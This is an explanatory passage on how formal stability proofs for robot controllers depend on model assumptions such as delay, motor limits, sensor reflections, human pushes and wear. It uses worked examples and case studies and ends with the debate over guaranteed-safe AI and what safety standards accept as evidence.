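and they have negative real parts only if τ is below 1 second. At τ = 1.5, the robot swings back and forth every 5.5 seconds, and each swing is 2.5 times as large as the one before. Replacing the 3 with another number does not help. The controller would also have to use the rate at which the tilt changes.

A shorter lag leaves the base controller stable but weakens the guarantee about the policy. At τ = 0.5, a policy with |w| ≤ 1 can drive an upright robot to a tilt of 1.3 rather than 0.5, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for policies with a gain below 0.97 rather than 2.

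### Theorems that cover a range of robots

A proof can cover many robots at once if it treats the uncertain numbers as variables:

Suppose that the plant follows x' = ax + u + d for all t ≥ 0, with a ≤ 1.5 and |d| ≤ 0.2. Suppose also that u is −3x + w clipped to [−2, 2], with |w| ≤ 1. If |x(0)| ≤ 0.8, then |x(t)| ≤ 0.8 for all t ≥ 0.

This holds because, at the edge x = 0.8, the command is at most −1.4, so x' is at most 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.2 = 0 and the robot cannot leave the range. The same argument applies at the other edge. The coefficient *a* may change while the robot moves, for example because liquid sloshes in its load. With several state variables, such changes need a separate argument, since switching between two stable systems can make the state grow.

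The disturbance d can also account for errors in the form of the equation. Gravity pulls on a tilted body in proportion to sin x, but the equation uses x. With a = 1.5, the difference is at most 0.124 for tilts up to 0.8, which leaves 0.076 of the bound on d for gusts and friction.

Assuming a wider range of values weakens the conclusion. Without the motor limit, the guaranteed bound on tilt is (1 + D)/(3 − A), where D bounds the disturbance and A bounds the coefficient. Raising A from 1.5 to 2.5 triples this bound from 0.8 to 2.4. Lag adds a state variable, so including it requires a new model and a new proof.

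A technician can now test each hypothesis. If *a* is at most 1.5, a small tilt in still air takes at least 0.46 seconds to double with the motors off, so a shorter doubling time contradicts the hypothesis. To test the motor limit, the technician can fix the robot to a stand, command a push of 2 and measure the force. Some checks can continue while the robot works, as with ModelPlex's plant monitor.

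### What measurements can give

System identification means estimating a model from recorded motion. Suppose an engineer lets the small robot fall ten times and gets ten estimates of *a*, with an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.07, below the theorem's limit of 1.5.

The interval is also valid only if the errors are independent and roughly normal, and the coefficient stays the same from fall to fall. If the clock runs 20 percent fast, every estimate is wrong by the same factor, and more falls only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Even when the assumptions hold, about one such interval in twenty misses the true value.

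Set-membership identification replaces probabilities with hard limits on the measurement error. Each measurement rules out some parameter values, and the true value must be among those that remain if the error limits are right. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, report that on real robot arms this method often leaves no values. Researchers then have to widen the error limits by hand. An empty result is still useful because it proves that at least one assumption was false.

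Data recorded while the base controller runs may not be enough to identify the robot's parameters. Suppose the motors' strength b is also unknown, so that x' = ax + bu. With u = −3x, the robot follows x' = (a − 3b)x, and the recordings determine only a − 3b. A decay rate of 2 fits both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 4, b = 2. If the engineer later softens the controller to u = −1.5x, the robot with a = 1 and b = 1 still recovers from a tilt, but the one with a = 4 and b = 2 falls. Adding a small known wobble to the command during the recording lets the engineer determine a and b separately. Control engineers call the requirement for such variation persistent excitation, and its simplest case is the condition φ ≠ 0 in the Lean example by Mejari and colleagues.

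### A robot arm with an unmodelled delay

Liu and colleagues tried to transfer guarantees to a real machine, a Schunk arm with six joints. They used conventional controllers and numerical software, not a learned policy or a proof assistant. An inner calculation cancels most of the arm's dynamics, so each joint should behave like q'' = u, where q is the joint's angle and u is the control input. The model adds unknown disturbances to this equation and to the position reading.

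The method chooses the smallest disturbances for which the model's reachable set contains every measured output, then picks the controller with the smallest guaranteed tracking error. The data came from 33 minutes of motion, sampled every 4 milliseconds. Treating almost every sample as the start of a new test gave 497,880 test cases per joint, but these overlap heavily, so they are far from independent.

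Only two of the six models compared included the communication delay of one sample in each direction. All six agreed with all the data, because the method enlarges the disturbances until each model fits. But the controllers designed from models without the delay had gains that were too high, and the real robot became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain of 10,000, while the most detailed model, which included the delay and a velocity estimator, led to 372.

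A phase-margin calculation that ignores the velocity estimator explains the failure. With the higher gain, the loop stays stable for delays up to about 6.8 milliseconds, but the detailed model has a delay of 8 milliseconds. With the lower gain, the limit is about 34 milliseconds. The original recordings came from a robot with gains near the lower value, so half a million test cases contained almost no evidence that the delay mattered.

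Liu and colleagues point out that agreement of this kind lets bounds on the outputs carry over from a model to a robot, but not stability, and that the bounds hold only for motions like the recorded ones. To address this, they run the new controller, add the resulting data and repeat the design until the new data agree with the model. With the most detailed model, one round was enough. The procedure requires running a controller on hardware before anyone knows that its model is adequate, and they warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator.

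They treated the motor limits as design constraints. From the peak torques, they calculated that the second joint could always accelerate at 7.27 radians per second squared, and they reserved 3 of that for the planned motion. The remaining 4.27 required a much gentler controller than the other joints had, with a position gain of about 24. They found the 7.27 figure by sampling random arm positions and speeds, so it is a well-supported estimate, not a proof.

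### Learned controllers and learned certificates

*Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network trained in a detailed simulation to control a crane. For the analysis, the researchers replaced the network with a quadratic polynomial and used a Lyapunov function to study the stability of the resulting loop, which also gave critical values for the crane's physical parameters. They then ran the network on the real crane without further training, over a wide range of states and parameters, and the experiments agreed with the analysis. This is good evidence for this crane, but the Lyapunov argument applies to the polynomial and would cover the network only with a proved bound on the difference between the two.

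Many commercial robots have closed software, so an engineer can record their motion but cannot read the controller. Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, proposes learning a Lyapunov function from such recordings. The inputs are the tracking error and its rate of change, and a neural network sets the coefficients of a quadratic function V. The stated condition is V' ≤ ε for some positive ε, whose value the paper does not specify.

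This condition is too weak to show stability. The small robot in free fall follows x' = x, and with V = x², V' stays below 0.001 until the tilt passes 0.022. For any ε, multiplying V by a small enough constant makes any finite recording satisfy the condition. The training procedure is stricter and penalises every recorded point where V does not fall at some minimum rate. Even a perfect score would describe only the recorded motion, and the paper reports no experimental figures. Shen runs the company that distributes the tool.

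### A verified racing car that hit the walls

The arm's error was in the model of the plant. A wrong model of perception can be worse, because perception errors can be large. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained twelve neural networks to steer a small racing car through hallways with right-angle turns. Each network received 21 distance readings from a laser scanner and returned a steering angle. They then used the verification tool Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start within a 20-centimetre range. The proof succeeded for seven of the networks.

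The researchers then tested the networks in a real hallway with the modelled dimensions. Each network drove the car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway.

| Networks | Safe runs with reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

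In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. The proofs assumed that every laser ray returns the distance to the wall, but a ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the scanner then reports open space where the wall is.

The table supports a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model. With the surfaces covered, verified networks were safe in 91 percent of runs and the others in 90 percent, so having a proof made no visible difference. The training algorithm mattered more. In the unmodified hallway, networks trained with one algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with the other in 22 of 60.

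The researchers reproduced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, so this fault can be modelled, but they could not train a network that handled the fault. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car again and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

Engineers usually add a second sensor of another type to catch what the first one misses. If a scanner and a camera each miss a wall once in 1,000 readings, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. A clean glass door can cause both to miss at once, so independence is another assumption to test.

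### People, unknown objects and wear

A person near a robot is hard to model because the person reacts to it. Someone who steadies the small robot with a force of three times the tilt acts like the policy w = −3x, and the loop becomes unstable if they react more than about 1.03 seconds late. For a robot that moves five times as fast, the limit is 0.2 seconds, which is about how long people take to react to what they see.

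A proof can assume only a limit on how hard the person pushes, instead of predicting what the person will do. With motors limited to 2 and a = 1, a steady push of 1.5 reduces the range of recoverable tilts in the direction of the push from 2 to 0.5. The theorem then applies only if the person never pushes harder than the assumed limit, which a clamp cannot enforce.

Such worst-case assumptions can prevent crashes in simulated driving. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a learned driver adapted to an ordinary model of the car in front crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs when that car braked hard. It never crashed with either of two verified overrides. Every run began in a state from which safe driving was possible, and the overrides kept enough distance for hard braking, so they did not rely on predictions of the other driver's normal behavior.

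Fan and colleagues represent an unknown object's mass and friction as intervals. To hold a cup of mass m between two fingers that each press with force N, friction has to satisfy 2μN ≥ mg. If the mass is at most 0.40 kilograms and the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.3, a force of 6.6 newtons is enough. But a wet 0.40-kilogram cup with a μ of only 0.15 needs 13.1 newtons, so it slips even though the calculation was correct. When the intervals are too wide for a certificate, the software instead estimates the chance of success by sampling and labels the plan accordingly. Before the robot touches an object, the friction interval is often just a guess from the object's appearance.

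Measurements of a robot become outdated as its parts wear. If the motors' strength falls to a fraction b of its original value, the small loop becomes x' = (1 − 3b)x + bw. The loop stays stable until the motors have lost two thirds of their strength, but the guaranteed limit on tilt grows well before then, from 0.5 for new motors to 1 at b = 0.5 and 2 at b = 0.4. An engineer can use that formula to set a maintenance rule, such as measuring b every month and retiring the motors at 0.6. Worn gears are harder to cover because they develop play, a gap within which the motor turns without moving the load. This changes the equation itself, not just a number in it.

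### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of argument from robots to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out the approach. A developer writes a world model, which predicts how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification in terms of that model. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it violates it.

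The main argument for this is that testing cannot give enough confidence. Tests are informative only if later conditions resemble the test conditions, and an adversary can search for conditions that do not. The paper compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade if built in the 1870s. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is partly fair, but bridge builders also rely on inspections, tested materials and large safety factors, because they do not expect the theory to match a particular bridge exactly.

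The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the level 1 model is an opaque trained simulator. Human experts have audited every part of a level 3 model, and a level 4 model comes with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. For the balancing robot, "the clamp's output never exceeds 1" comes close to level 5, since it depends only on the computer. "The tilt never exceeds 0.5" cannot reach that level, because it is false in a world where the robot carries a heavier load.

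Critics reply that the world model is the weak point. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library supports formal verification as one tool among several, but argues that a world model only shifts the problem to convincing others that the model matches reality. The speaker would prefer to spend that effort analysing specific threats directly.

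The advocates concede part of this. They write that a model's assumptions may hold only some of the time, so it should be possible to monitor them during operation, and that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to interpret. They suggest allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting it, much like the bounded push above. As an example of a hand-made model for self-driving cars, they cite a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, apparently the published version of the racing-car study. The example is awkward because the real car crashed as a result of what that model left out.

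*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is persuasive when danger depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as distance to an obstacle and braking strength. For a household robot that meets new objects and people every day, the critics are more persuasive, because nobody can list in advance which omissions from the model will matter. Even for a single laboratory arm, models that left out an 8-millisecond delay led to controllers that made the robot unstable, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to know beforehand which dynamics are relevant without experience. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research aims, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

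A planned test of the idea will now be smaller. ARIA, a British public research funder, set up the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme to demonstrate AI in physical applications with quantitative safety guarantees. It has since cancelled the second funding call for those applications and shifted its main demonstrations towards cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to general AI advancing faster than expected, not to physical guarantees proving infeasible. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, adds that results come back much faster in information technology.

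The revised plan still includes control systems with physical parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check most carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs.

### What safety standards accept

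Safety standards give a formal proof some credit as evidence about software. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both grade safety functions by how reliable they must be. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends formal proof for verifying software at its two middle levels and highly recommends it at the top level. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at the two highest of its four levels. For industrial robots, ISO 10218 refers to related machinery standards for the reliability of functions such as an emergency stop. Under all of these standards, a manufacturer that has a proof about the controller must still test the physical system.

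Testing alone cannot establish the stricter grades either. The third of IEC 61508's four levels allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of continuous operation. A manufacturer would need to run the robot for about 30 million hours without such a failure, or 3,400 years for one machine, to show this with 95 percent confidence. Manufacturers therefore combine component failure rates, analysis and tests. A stability theorem can support the analysis, but it provides no failure rate because it does not give the probability that its assumptions hold.
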